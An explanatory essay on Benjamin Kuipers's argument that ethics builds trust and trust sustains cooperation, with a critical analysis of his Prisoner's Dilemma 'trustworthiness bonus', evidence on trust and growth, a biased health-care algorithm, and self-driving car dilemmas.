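# Benjamin Kuipers on trust, cooperation and the critique of self-interested rationality

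## How ethics, trust and cooperation sustain a society

Benjamin Kuipers is a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who works on artificial intelligence and robotics. In a 2022 essay and a shorter 2023 article, he argues that human societies depend on cooperation, that cooperation needs trust, and that ethics teaches people, among other things, how to be trustworthy. He uses this argument to criticize a common way of modelling decisions, in which each decision-maker counts only its own gain. He argues that under such models, a decision-maker should exploit anyone who trusts it, and that a society whose people, companies and AI systems reason this way may lose the trust it depends on.

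Kuipers turned to ethics only near retirement. According to Mackenzie's *A Focus on Trust*, a profile in the Swarthmore College magazine, he took a mathematics degree at Swarthmore, obtained conscientious objector status during the Vietnam War, and went on to MIT. Under the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky he worked on "cognitive maps", which represent the space a robot moves through using only its sensor data. This work reflected a larger interest in commonsense knowledge, meaning what everyone knows about space, objects and physical change without knowing how they know it. After a postdoctoral year on money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, he realised that his only prospective sponsors wanted the maps for cruise missiles, and he resolved never to take military funding again. He granted that the military pays for some virtuous research, but he told Trinity News that his refusal was "a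 testimony", and that a testimony must be visible to be useful. He later approached ethics as one more domain of commonsense knowledge. His models of the physical world had contained a single decision-maker, whereas ethics concerns what to do when there are many. Now emeritus, he was still teaching a course called Ethics for AI and Robotics in 2026. *Reading Assignments for CSE/ROB 543* (Kuipers, 2026) lists his own 2022 essay for the fourth lecture.

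### Terms

In *Trust and Cooperation*, Kuipers (2022) defines an agent as anything, natural or artificial, that perceives its environment, builds an internal picture of it and acts to pursue goals. He defines a society as a collection of agents that share an environment and interact, so each agent has to consider what the others do. Utility, in his usage, is a number that expresses how much an agent prefers an outcome. That preference need not be selfish. For example, a parent's utility may rise as their child's health improves.

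Cooperation means that two or more agents act together for a common purpose or benefit. They must also have goals of their own, which can conflict with the common one. Kuipers therefore excludes the machines that relay data across the internet, although engineers sometimes describe them as cooperating. These machines have too little freedom in their decisions to count as agents.

A partner with real freedom can do less than a fair share of the work or take more than a fair share of the proceeds. Kuipers therefore adopts a definition of trust from management research, published by Denise Rousseau and colleagues in 1998, as a willingness to accept vulnerability because one has positive expectations of the other party. A trustworthy agent justifies those expectations by not exploiting people who make themselves vulnerable. People judge trustworthiness by ability, benevolence and integrity. A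 social norm is a rule of conduct that members of a society expect one another to follow. Ethics is a body of knowledge about how to act in particular situations and what sort of person to be. Kuipers compares it to knowing how to prepare a food or build a boat, which a society also accumulates and hands on.

### From ethical principles to resources

Kuipers (2023), in *AI and Society*, calls his account the ETC framework, for ethics, trust and cooperation. It describes a causal chain that begins with a society's ethical principles, from which people learn how to be trustworthy and how to recognise trustworthiness in others. From "Keep your promises", for instance, people learn to keep their own promises and to check whether others have kept theirs. Trusting others benefits people when enough of those others are trustworthy, but otherwise it only exposes them to exploitation.

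In Kuipers's account, trust gives a society more resources in two ways. First, people cooperate with partners they know in what he calls positive-sum interactions, where total gains exceed total losses. In an example he takes from the writer Robert Wright, a tribe kills a whale and has more meat than it can eat before the meat spoils. The surplus is worth little to the hunters but a great deal to hungry neighbours, who can offer a share of their own next catch in return. Both groups gain, provided that the hunters trust the promise. Second, people who do not know each other follow the same social norms, and so save what they would otherwise spend on guarding against exploitation or recovering from it. The society can use the added resources to meet threats, take opportunities and support its members.

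Kuipers also argues that a community can build trust and cooperation through duties that seem only to drain its resources, such as caring for disabled members who may be unable to give anything back. A hunter or soldier who has seen this care has reason to believe that the community will do the same for him, so he will take risks for the group that he would otherwise refuse.

Kuipers's standard example of trust among strangers is traffic. A driver with a green light goes through an intersection at speed because she counts on other drivers to stop at the red. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann described trust as a mechanism for reducing complexity, because someone who trusts can act "as though there were only certain possibilities in the future". In AI terms, trust reduces the computation needed to plan. If a driver will cross ten intersections on green, and the cross traffic at each one may or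 may not stop, a plan that provides for every combination must cover 2¹⁰, or 1,024, cases. A driver who trusts the others plans for one case and glances down the side streets in case she is wrong, which takes less effort than planning for all the other cases.

Self-interest is nearly enough to keep drivers on the correct side of the road, since a driver gains nothing by keeping left when everyone else keeps right. But a driver in a hurry can gain by running a red light at other people's risk. Because drivers can exploit others in this way, the norm of stopping at red lights requires trust in Kuipers's sense. The police enforce both rules, but Kuipers follows the legal scholar Eric Posner in holding that most trustworthy behaviour comes from voluntary compliance rather than fear of penalties.

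### The evolutionary background

Kuipers draws on two bodies of work on human evolution to explain why ethics has this function. The psychologist Michael Tomasello's group gave similar tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The apes and the children performed similarly on problems about space, objects and causes but very differently on social ones. Tomasello attributes the difference to shared intentions. In his account, about 400,000 years ago early humans became able to form a joint "we" with a partner. For example, when two people hunt antelope, one chasing and one spearing, each owes it to the pair to fill their role and has a right to a share of the catch. About 100,000 years ago, as groups grew and competed, people extended this "we" to the whole community, with norms that bound every member. Children go through the same two stages, at around nine months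 and three years of age.

Genes change too slowly to explain the upheavals of the last 10,000 years, so Kuipers draws on Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich, who argue that culture itself evolves. People learn beliefs and practices from teaching and imitation, with errors and improvements, and they tend to copy those who survive and prosper. Over generations, a group can accumulate skills that no individual could invent in a lifetime. If ethics is part of culture, principles that help a group cooperate should tend to spread.

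The words "tend to" matter because, as Kuipers notes, ideas also spread when they are easy to pass on, and some harmful ones last a long time before they die out. He cites human sacrifice among the Aztecs and Incas as an example. A norm's survival is therefore weak evidence that it benefits a society. The evolutionary work makes the chain from ethics to trust to cooperation plausible and explains why moral codes vary, but it does not test the separate links.

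### Evidence for the links

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tests the tie between ethics and cooperation more directly. The three Oxford anthropologists hold that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. From game theory and biology they derived seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, and they predicted that people everywhere would regard all seven as morally good. They then collected 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources in the ethnographic records of 60 societies, a stratified random sample from six world regions. Two of them coded every paragraph. Another person, who did not know the hypothesis, coded the 1,426 that seemed relevant, and the three coders settled their disagreements in discussion. Of the resulting 962 observations of moral approval or disapproval, 961 were approving.

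| Behaviour | Approving paragraphs | Societies, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 218 | 54 |
| Helping kin | 214 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 35 |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 9 |

The one exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia. An ethnographer reported that they admired open theft as a show of dominance, but seven other paragraphs described their respect for property.

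The near-unanimity is striking, but it is partly due to the coding rules, which counted the mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval. Fairness was found in only nine societies, partly because the coders excluded general praise of sharing. The records also didn't show how strongly people held each value or which one prevailed in a conflict. More important for Kuipers's purposes, trust hardly figures in the study except as one example under reciprocity, and Curry and colleagues did not ask whether societies that prize cooperation do better.

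Economists have studied that last question. Countries where more people say that "most people can be trusted" are richer on average, but wealth and security may themselves make people trusting. Algan and Cahuc (2010), in *Inherited Trust and Growth*, tried to separate cause from effect by measuring trust outside the countries concerned. They used American survey answers from the descendants of immigrants from 24 countries or regions, on the assumption that families hand down some of the trust their forebears brought with them. By sorting respondents according to birth date and generation, they estimated the trust inherited from each country for two periods, around 1935 and around 2000. The model they wanted to estimate has this form:

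Y = a₀ + a₁S + a₂X + F(country) + F(period) + error

Y is income per person, S is trust, with inherited trust as a proxy, and X covers things that change over time, such as earlier income and political institutions. F(country) covers what stayed fixed in a country, such as its geography. The coefficient a₁ then shows how income changed when trust changed.

Changes in inherited trust were associated with 45 percent of the variation in income changes between the two periods, measured relative to Sweden. Using the full set of controls, Algan and Cahuc calculated that income per person in 2000 would have been 17 percent higher in Italy, 6 percent higher in Britain and 69 percent higher in Russia if those countries had had Sweden's level of inherited trust. Their figure for Africa, which they treat as a single unit, is 546 percent. They call it an extreme case, and the figure is hard to take literally.

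The design rules out the worry that present income produces trust, since Italy's present income can hardly shape what an Italian-American learned from her grandparents. But it assumes that earlier generations' trust affects income only through the trust of people alive now, and it relies on very few data points. Müller, Uslaner and Torgler (2012), in *Inherited Trust and Growth – Comment*, objected that most of the 1935 estimates come from tiny samples. When they measured trust in the home countries using survey waves they considered more reliable, its relationship with the trust inherited in 1935 became much weaker. They did not dispute the link between inherited trust and growth, but the causal claim depends on change since 1935, so poor estimates for that year weaken it.

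Market activity may also increase trust. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke examined the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups and found that trust and universalist moral values, which extend concern beyond one's own community, were more prominent where people used money and traded with other communities. He offers tentative evidence that markets caused part of the difference. This fits Kuipers's remark that access to a market gives people a motive to follow its norms, and it suggests that prosperity and trust reinforce each other. On present evidence, trust probably contributes to prosperity, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

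### Does cooperation need trust, and is ethics only about cooperation?

Karen Cook, Russell Hardin and Margaret Levi dispute the link from trust to cooperation in their book *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005). In their view, we trust people when we think they have made our interests partly their own, and much cooperation succeeds without such trust. Kuipers replies that this definition is too narrow and closer to devoted love than to what most people mean by trust. He holds that anyone who accepts vulnerability in the expectation that a partner will not exploit it is trusting that partner, even if the two are not close.

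Kuipers has a reasonable case for his use of the word "trust". But his definition comes close to making the link between trust and cooperation true by stipulation, because he classes cooperation under a credible threat of punishment as coerced and sets it aside. How much of a society's cooperation rests on vulnerability that people accept freely, and how much on contracts, courts and police, is still a factual question. If institutions can sustain most cooperation, a society can lose a good deal of trust and still function. Kuipers's argument therefore depends on Posner more than the brief mention in *Trust and Cooperation* suggests.

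Kuipers agrees with the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who accepts that morality began as a means to cooperation and remains essential to it, but rejects as the "Cooperation Dogma" the claim that it is nothing more. Kuipers criticises Curry and colleagues for making that claim. In a comment on their study, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people everywhere moralise about sex and the treatment of the dead, and that showing cooperation to be moral does not show that other things are not. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban added the Indian prohibition on killing cows, which in their view has nothing to do with cooperation and has caused starvation. Curry and colleagues replied that such a taboo might express gratitude or mark membership of a group. With enough ingenuity, one can connect almost any rule to cooperation in this way, so the claim that morality is only a means to cooperation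 is hard to refute. Kuipers needs only the more modest claim that supporting trust is one of the things ethics does.

### Outsiders, and the question of what is right

The norms that build trust within a group can harm outsiders. Customs of dress, speech and table manners show who belongs, and people who presume members are more trustworthy than strangers cooperate more readily with members. Kuipers acknowledges that this presumption also encourages discrimination and racism. It may also make the group poorer, since, as Algan and Cahuc note, markets work badly where people trust only a small circle. Some of the evolutionary advantage of cooperation was military. Kuipers quotes Darwin on how a tribe of loyal and courageous members conquers its neighbours, an outcome that is positive-sum only for the victors.

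Kuipers concedes that, historically, a trusting, cooperative and strong society may still treat others badly, especially by present-day ethical standards. The chain does not supply those standards, since a slave-holding society whose free members trust one another could satisfy every link in it. Kuipers presents his account as descriptive ethics, which studies how ethics works among people, rather than normative ethics, which asks how they ought to act. Such an account can support conditional advice, for example that if a society is to thrive, its members had better be trustworthy. To turn this advice into a duty, one must add that the society's thriving is worth having and specify how it may treat outsiders. One attractive reply is to count the outsiders as members, so that exploiting them also destroys trust within the society, but the reason for counting them would have to be moral, such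 as the equal standing of persons. The chain also does not help someone who belongs to two societies with conflicting principles, such as a family and a nation, to choose between them. Kuipers leaves that decision to the individual.

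## The Prisoner's Dilemma and the case against self-interested utility

In what Kuipers regards as the leading AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write that "a rational agent should choose the action that maximizes the agent's expected utility". Kuipers (2018), in *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, gives the rule in symbols:

EU(a | e) = Σ P(result of a is s | a, e) × U(s)

Here a is an action, e is the evidence the agent has, and s is a state of the world that might follow. For each state, the agent multiplies the state's utility, U(s), by the probability that the action will lead to it. The sum of these products is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the largest sum.

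The rule does not specify U. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory, showed that any agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximizing some utility function. Kuipers accepts this but points out in *Trust and Cooperation* that there is no guarantee that this function is the one a modeller has written down. His criticism of the Prisoner's Dilemma concerns this possible difference between the two functions.

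### The game

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker made up the story about prisoners to explain it to psychologists at Stanford. In Kuipers's 2022 version, the police separate you from your partner in crime and offer each of you a deal. If only one of you testifies, that one goes free and the other gets four years. If both testify, each gets three years, and if neither does, each gets one. To cooperate is to stay silent, and to defect is to testify. With years in jail as negative numbers and your own payoff first, the game looks like this:

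| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
| You defect | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

One action dominates another if it gives an agent a better outcome whatever the others do. Defecting dominates here, because it saves you a year whether your partner talks or not. The expected-utility formula gives the same result. If p is the probability that your partner cooperates, the expected utility is 3p − 4 for cooperating and 3p − 3 for defecting. Defecting is better by one year for every value of p, so how much you trust your partner doesn't affect which action is better.

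A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in this game. If both prisoners stayed silent, the pair would serve two years instead of six, but mutual silence is not an equilibrium because either prisoner could then go free by testifying.

The problem also arises in larger groups. In the Public Goods Game, people pay into a pool that the organiser multiplies and divides equally. Suppose four people have $10 each and the organiser doubles the pool. If everyone contributes the full $10, each leaves with $20. But each dollar paid in returns only 50 cents to the person who paid it, so someone who keeps their $10 while the other three contribute theirs leaves with $25. In equilibrium, nobody contributes.

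### Kuipers's argument

Kuipers's case against self-interested utility has five steps:

1. AI researchers treat maximizing expected utility as the definition of rational action.
2. In practice, they usually equate an agent's utility with its own reward.
3. Agents with such utilities defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma.
4. When both defect, both do worse than if both had cooperated.
5. A model that leads its users to such a result has left out something important, in this case trustworthiness.

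The claims about defection and its results follow from arithmetic. AI courses also clearly teach expected utility as the standard of good decisions. For example, lecture slides from UMass (2011) present it as a formal version of "doing the right thing".

Kuipers gives less support for his claim about practice. He explains that game theorists took self-interested utility from recreational games, where it is appropriate, and that broader measures are hard to implement. Kuipers (2016), in *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots*, adds that AI researchers seldom seriously propose a utility based on everyone's welfare. He offers no survey, and engineers who build teams of robots often give the whole team one shared reward. But Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, also describes the self-interested actor as the basis of game theory's main models, so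 Kuipers's claim seems fair as a description of the default.

Self-interested utility is easy to confuse with utilitarianism, which also tells agents to maximize utility but counts everyone's good. Mackenzie conflates the two by describing utilitarianism as each agent striving to maximize its own utility function. A utilitarian prisoner would add the two prison sentences together, find that silence saves the pair two years whatever her partner does, and cooperate. Kuipers does not adopt this solution. He objects that utilitarianism can favour distant strangers over one's own family and can justify repellent acts for the greater good.

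### A bonus for trustworthiness

Kuipers instead adds a term to each player's utility for the trustworthiness that player has shown, +1 for cooperating and −1 for defecting. The 2022 game then becomes:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| You defect | −1, −3 | −4, −4 |

Cooperation is now better by one point whatever the partner does, so two players who each maximize their own utility will both stay silent.

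Let b be the size of both the bonus for cooperating and the penalty for defecting. A player who cooperates instead of defecting gains b and avoids losing b, a difference of 2b. Cooperation is dominant when 2b exceeds what the player would otherwise gain by defecting, whether the other player cooperates or defects. In the 2022 game that gain is 1 in both cases, so b must exceed 0.5. In jail terms, 2b can be read as the most extra years a prisoner would accept to avoid betraying a partner. Kuipers's prisoners would accept up to two extra years, and betrayal saves them only one, so cooperation is dominant.

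In his 2023 article, Kuipers uses a game in which partners earn rewards:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so b must exceed 1. The bonus of exactly 1 that worked for the prisoners leaves a tie against a cooperator, since 3 + 1 and 5 − 1 are both 4. Smaller bonuses have an odd effect:

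| Bonus in the 2023 game | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Defect | Defect |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Defect | Cooperate |
| Exactly 1 | Either | Cooperate |
| Above 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate |

With a bonus of 0.75, for instance, there is an equilibrium in which one player defects while the other cooperates. Small changes to the prison terms also matter. Kuipers's lecture slides, *Why and How Should Robots Behave Ethically?*, give the betrayed prisoner five years rather than four. A bonus of 1 then leaves a prisoner who expects betrayal indifferent between cooperating (−5 + 1) and defecting (−3 − 1), since both yield −4.

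Kuipers admits that his solution is sensitive to the values chosen, and a better constant would not fix this. If every prison sentence in the 2022 game were ten times as long, the bonus b would have to exceed 5. An agent with a fixed bonus therefore cooperates when little is at stake but defects when it has much to gain by doing so.

People behave somewhat like this. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, subjects played eight Prisoner's Dilemmas with different payoffs, in which one player moved after the other. Few second movers matched their partner's choice in all eight games. They were more likely to match it when defecting would have gained them less or hurt the partner more. A bonus that grew with the harm done by betrayal would therefore describe people's behavior better than a fixed one.

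### Is it still a Prisoner's Dilemma?

The British economist Ken Binmore has long criticised attempts to show that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is rational. In his introductory book *Game Theory* (2007), he argues that payoffs represent what a player would choose, all things considered. If Alice would stay silent once she knew Bob had, silence must have the higher payoff for her, so she was never in a Prisoner's Dilemma. By this standard, Kuipers has merely analysed a different game. Kuipers replies that "this is exactly the point", because the original payoff table was the wrong model of the situation.

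The two men agree on more than this exchange suggests. Lehtinen (2011) explains in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* that Binmore separates modelling a game, which includes setting the payoffs, from analysing it, which means working out what players with those payoffs will do. Modellers should include everything that motivates the players in the payoffs from the start. Lehtinen disputes Binmore's idea that choices define payoffs, because players never get to choose among all of a game's outcomes. But he agrees that if someone cooperates in a supposed Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoff table did not fully describe that person's motives and constraints. In these terms, Kuipers criticises the modelling but accepts the analysis.

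Kuipers holds that when utility maximization "fails to maximize utility" in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the model must be incorrect. Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, sees nothing to explain. He compares asking why rational players don't cooperate to asking why strong swimmers drown with their feet in concrete, since the game lacks the conditions for rational cooperation.

Binmore is right about the logic. Each defector maximizes its own utility, given what the other does, even though the joint outcome is bad. Some real situations work this way. Two petrol stations, for example, may cut prices until neither makes much profit, though both would earn more if both kept prices high. A model of this case may be complete, and drivers benefit from the lower prices. A bad joint outcome is a good reason to check the payoffs, but showing that they are wrong requires evidence that the players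 have other concerns or face further consequences. Kuipers can often supply this evidence, since people who exploit a partner may damage their reputations and lose later offers of cooperation.

Laboratory evidence doesn't settle the matter. Kuipers notes that people in economic games often trust one another, and are often right to. Binmore reports that slightly more than half of inexperienced players cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only about 10 percent still do after ten or so trials. He attributes the decline to learning. But the decline would also occur if people started out trusting and stopped after meeting defectors, as Kuipers's account would predict.

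### Unselfish preferences

Many economists would object that utility theory does not assume that people are selfish. Binmore says maximizing a payoff implies nothing about people's motives except that they pursue their goals consistently. Gintis (2005) likewise holds that rational choice requires only consistent preferences, which can include concern for other people.

Kuipers accepts this objection, since his own definition of utility allows unselfish preferences. "It is the model that is wrong, not the math," he told Mackenzie. The objection therefore doesn't refute his complaint about usual practice, but it does rule out any claim that selfishness follows from expected-utility theory itself.

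### Repeated play

Self-interested players can also cooperate if they expect to meet again. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose that each player cooperates until the other defects, and defects forever after. Write R for the payoff from mutual cooperation, T for the payoff from defecting on a cooperator, and P for the payoff from mutual defection. A player who keeps cooperating receives R in every round, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. One who defects receives T once and P from then on, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

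δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The threshold is (0 + 1)/(0 + 3), or 1/3, for the 2022 game and (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2, for the 2023 game. So even without a bonus, cooperation is an equilibrium in both games for players who value the next round at least half as much as the present one.

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which computer programs played the repeated game against one another. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move, won both. In a review of Axelrod's work, Binmore says the main tournament, which followed a pilot round, involved 63 strategies. He credits Axelrod as a pioneer in studying how evolution selects among equilibria, but rejects his claims for tit-for-tat. A strategy's score in a tournament depends on the other entries. Tit-for-tat also forgives a partner as soon as the partner cooperates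 again, which weakens the deterrent. In the 2023 game, a partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating does better than a steady cooperator unless δ is at least 2/3.

Kuipers calls these results fragile because they differ between finite and infinite sequences, usually assume that people play the same game repeatedly, and require implausible amounts of memory and inference. He is right about finite sequences. If both players know which round is last, they have no reason to cooperate in it. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

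In real life, though, people seldom know which meeting will be the last. In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) relies on the folk theorem, the result that players in an indefinitely repeated game can sustain cooperation by punishing defectors. He cites the anthropologist Jean Ensminger's work with the Orma people of East Africa, who gave generously in a public goods experiment without punishment. Her assistants immediately recognised it as the "harambee" game, after the village collections for projects such as schools, in which villagers strictly enforce contributions. The Orma may have given generously in the one-off experiment out of habits formed in these repeated collections.

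Later theory also covers people who keep changing partners. In 1992, the economist Michihiro Kandori showed that strangers can sustain cooperation if anyone who suffers a defection starts defecting against others, so that the original defector eventually suffers too. This arrangement is fragile because a single mistake can ruin cooperation for everyone. But if people carry some visible record of their past conduct, the community can punish only the offender.

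Kuipers's criticism is therefore too sweeping where people have reputations. But repetition makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium no matter how patient the players are, and Binmore thinks societies need norms to select a better equilibrium. Self-interested players in these models also defect whenever they would gain more than they would later lose, as when they deal once with a stranger who can tell no one, a case where Kuipers's bonus still applies.

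### Trusting and being trustworthy

The bonus has its own weakness, because the agent receives it even for cooperating with someone who is exploiting the agent. Suppose a prisoner with a bonus of 1 knows that her partner, who has no such bonus, will testify. Silence is worth −4 + 1 = −3 to her, and testifying is worth −3 − 1 = −4, so she stays silent and serves four years while her partner goes free. In the 2023 game, an agent with a bonus of 1.5 would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always defects. The agent would earn nothing, and the defector would earn 50.

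Such an agent is trustworthy, but it does not need trust in Kuipers's sense, because it cooperates whatever it expects of its partner. Kuipers comes closest to answering this when he draws a comparison with poker, where a good player must judge an opponent's character as well as the cards. But that judgement changes the probabilities, P, in the expected-utility formula, while Kuipers's bonus changes the utilities, U, and a model of trust between partners needs to include both.

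In the trust game in Kuipers's lecture slides, Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he turns the combined $15 into $40, then either splits it equally or keeps it all. A self-interested Bob keeps it, so Alice should not invest if she knows this about him. If she thinks he will share with probability p, investing is worth 20p dollars to her, and she should invest when p exceeds one half. In 2023, Kuipers wrote that utilities based purely on individual gain leave "no way to reason about trust or trustworthiness". That goes too far, since even a self-interested Alice can reason about whether Bob is trustworthy. But she cannot explain why he would share in a single game unless his utility includes something besides money. If it included a bonus b for sharing and an equal penalty for keeping everything, like Kuipers's, Bob would share only if b exceeded $10.

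A small change to the Prisoner's Dilemma gives trust a similar role. Suppose a prisoner loses an extra two points for testifying against a silent partner, but not for testifying against one who also testifies, since that exploits nobody. Silence is now the best reply to silence, scoring −1 rather than −2, and testimony is still the best reply to testimony, scoring −3 rather than −4. Each prisoner should cooperate if the other is more likely than not to do so. Game theorists call this kind of game a Stag Hunt. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and the players need trust to reach the better one. This game fits Kuipers's account of cooperation better than his revised table does.

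### Changing the account of rational choice

Other critics keep the payoffs and revise the idea of rationality. In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", the economist Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy, in which another person's suffering makes you worse off, from commitment, in which you act on principle even though you expect to be worse off yourself. Sympathy fits easily into a utility function. Sen argued that commitment breaks the link between people's choices and their welfare, so a single ranking of preferences cannot represent both. Binmore, as Lehtinen reports, would include both motives in the payoffs. That works if utility only describes what people choose, but then a higher utility no longer means that someone is better off, since the prisoner whose bonus raises her payoff from −4 to −3 still serves four years.

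In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier kept the original payoffs and argued that it is rational to become a constrained maximizer, someone who cooperates with partners they expect to cooperate and defects against the rest. In Kuipers's game, two constrained maximizers serve one year each instead of the three years each that two ordinary maximizers serve. Constrained maximizers also avoid the exploitation that Kuipers's agent risks, but only if people can tell what sort of partner they face. Binmore replies that any newspaper contains plenty of examples of successful deceit. Gauthier's argument does not require perfect detection, but it weakens as deception becomes easier.

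Istrate examines a different rule, under which each player chooses the action that would be best if everyone chose it. Two players who follow it cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. However, he shows that when players may randomise, finding the best such choice is computationally intractable in general, even in two-player games with identical roles, which limits the rule's use for artificial agents.

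Kuipers's revision is less radical than any of these. His prisoners still maximize their own utility, and they cooperate because cooperation has become the dominant strategy. He therefore criticizes the habit of equating utility with an agent's own reward, but leaves the mathematics of expected utility intact. Because that mathematics works with any consistent utility function, a designer can leave out trustworthiness and still call the resulting advice to defect "rational".

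## How incomplete decision models can damage trust

Kuipers sees the usual payoff table for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which omits trustworthiness, as one case of a problem that affects all reasoning. The physical and social world is too complex for any person or computer to reason about in full, so both use models that include a few relevant factors and treat everything else as negligible.

### When an omission does harm

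Kuipers's main example in *Trust and Cooperation* comes from astronomy. To calculate orbits, astronomers treat the Sun, each planet and each spacecraft as a point mass, as if all its matter were at its centre. This makes the calculation possible, and it works well. But a point has no surface, so the model cannot represent the difference between Europe and Asia. To predict an eclipse, astronomers first use point masses to calculate the orbits of the Earth and Moon, then use a second model, which includes the real sizes of these bodies, to find where the shadow will fall.

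Whether an omission does harm depends on what the model is for. A model that ignores air resistance works well enough for a jump off a garage roof, but for a jump from an aeroplane it wrongly predicts that a parachute would not help. Kuipers thinks the most dangerous models are those that are usually right, because their users gain confidence in them and are unprepared for the unusual case.

Kuipers calls the factors in a model "known unknowns", since users know that they need values for them. Whatever the model leaves out is an "unknown unknown". People normally use this phrase for things that nobody has thought of, but Kuipers also includes factors that an engineer left out on purpose, since these are still invisible to whoever later reasons with the model, especially a machine.

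### An algorithm that mistook cost for illness

Kuipers illustrates the problem with an algorithm for assessing patients' medical needs. He attributes it to an insurance company, but *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial product used at a large academic hospital. The hospital ran a programme that gave patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims to score patients. Those above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

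The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year without using race, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. The researchers compared its scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, but care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions. Possible reasons include poverty, discrimination and Black patients' lower trust in the health system.

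To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They also trained new models on the hospital's data. The highest-risk group was 14.1 percent Black when a model predicted costs and 26.7 percent Black when it predicted chronic conditions. Doctors corrected little of the bias, as the patients who enrolled were 19.2 percent Black, compared with 18.3 percent expected from a random draw among patients with the same scores.

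This fits Kuipers's warning about false confidence, since anyone who checked the predictions against actual costs would have found them accurate. But the algorithm was predicting the wrong thing, so more information would not necessarily have helped. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that extra information can make a model with the wrong target worse. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, since police there catch a larger share of them. Adding neighbourhood data to a model trained to predict arrests will improve its arrest predictions, but the model will then rate that person as the greater risk, which makes it worse at predicting crime.

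In a decision model, the utility function defines what the agent aims for. If it counts only the agent's own reward, better information about which partners are trusting may simply help the agent choose whom to exploit. This supports Kuipers's decision to include trustworthiness in the utility function.

### The self-driving car and the earlier decision

A model can also leave out time. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used an online survey to collect 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. In a typical scenario, a self-driving car is speeding towards pedestrians on a narrow street. It can either kill them all or crash into a barrier, killing all its passengers. Participants learned details such as the victims' ages, sexes and social class, then chose who should die. The researchers inferred from the answers how much people valued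 each characteristic. According to PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians*, respondents everywhere preferred to save people over animals and the young over the old, but other preferences varied with culture and economic status.

Kuipers calls this situation the Deadly Dilemma and thinks the survey starts too late in the sequence of events. Good drivers continually ask whether their speed would let them respond to a sudden hazard. A driver who sees a ball bounce into the road should slow down because a child may be following it. In the Moral Machine scenario, the car should have slowed where the street narrowed, which Kuipers calls the "upstream decision point".

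Suppose a car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but only about 9 metres from 30 km/h. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, only the slower car can stop in time. Driving at the lower speed adds only about ten seconds on a street 200 metres long. A model that begins when the pedestrian appears leaves out this safe option, which was available at the top of the street, and contains only terrible ones.

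A car already in the dilemma cannot go back and slow down, so Kuipers assigns the responsibility to those who design cars and teach drivers. He proposes norms for robots in *Perspectives on Ethics of AI* (2020). A robot should never deliberately harm a person, should be no more likely than a skilled and alert human to harm one accidentally, and must learn to anticipate and avoid Deadly Dilemmas.

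One objection is that even a careful car may face such a choice, for example if its brakes fail. Kuipers replies that neither people nor robots can see well enough in an emergency to know that exactly two outcomes are possible and both are fatal. Most situations that look like this will turn out to be near misses. The car should therefore brake as hard as it can and steer to minimise the risk of injury. If someone still dies, the car has not chosen a victim and has done as well as a skilled driver would.

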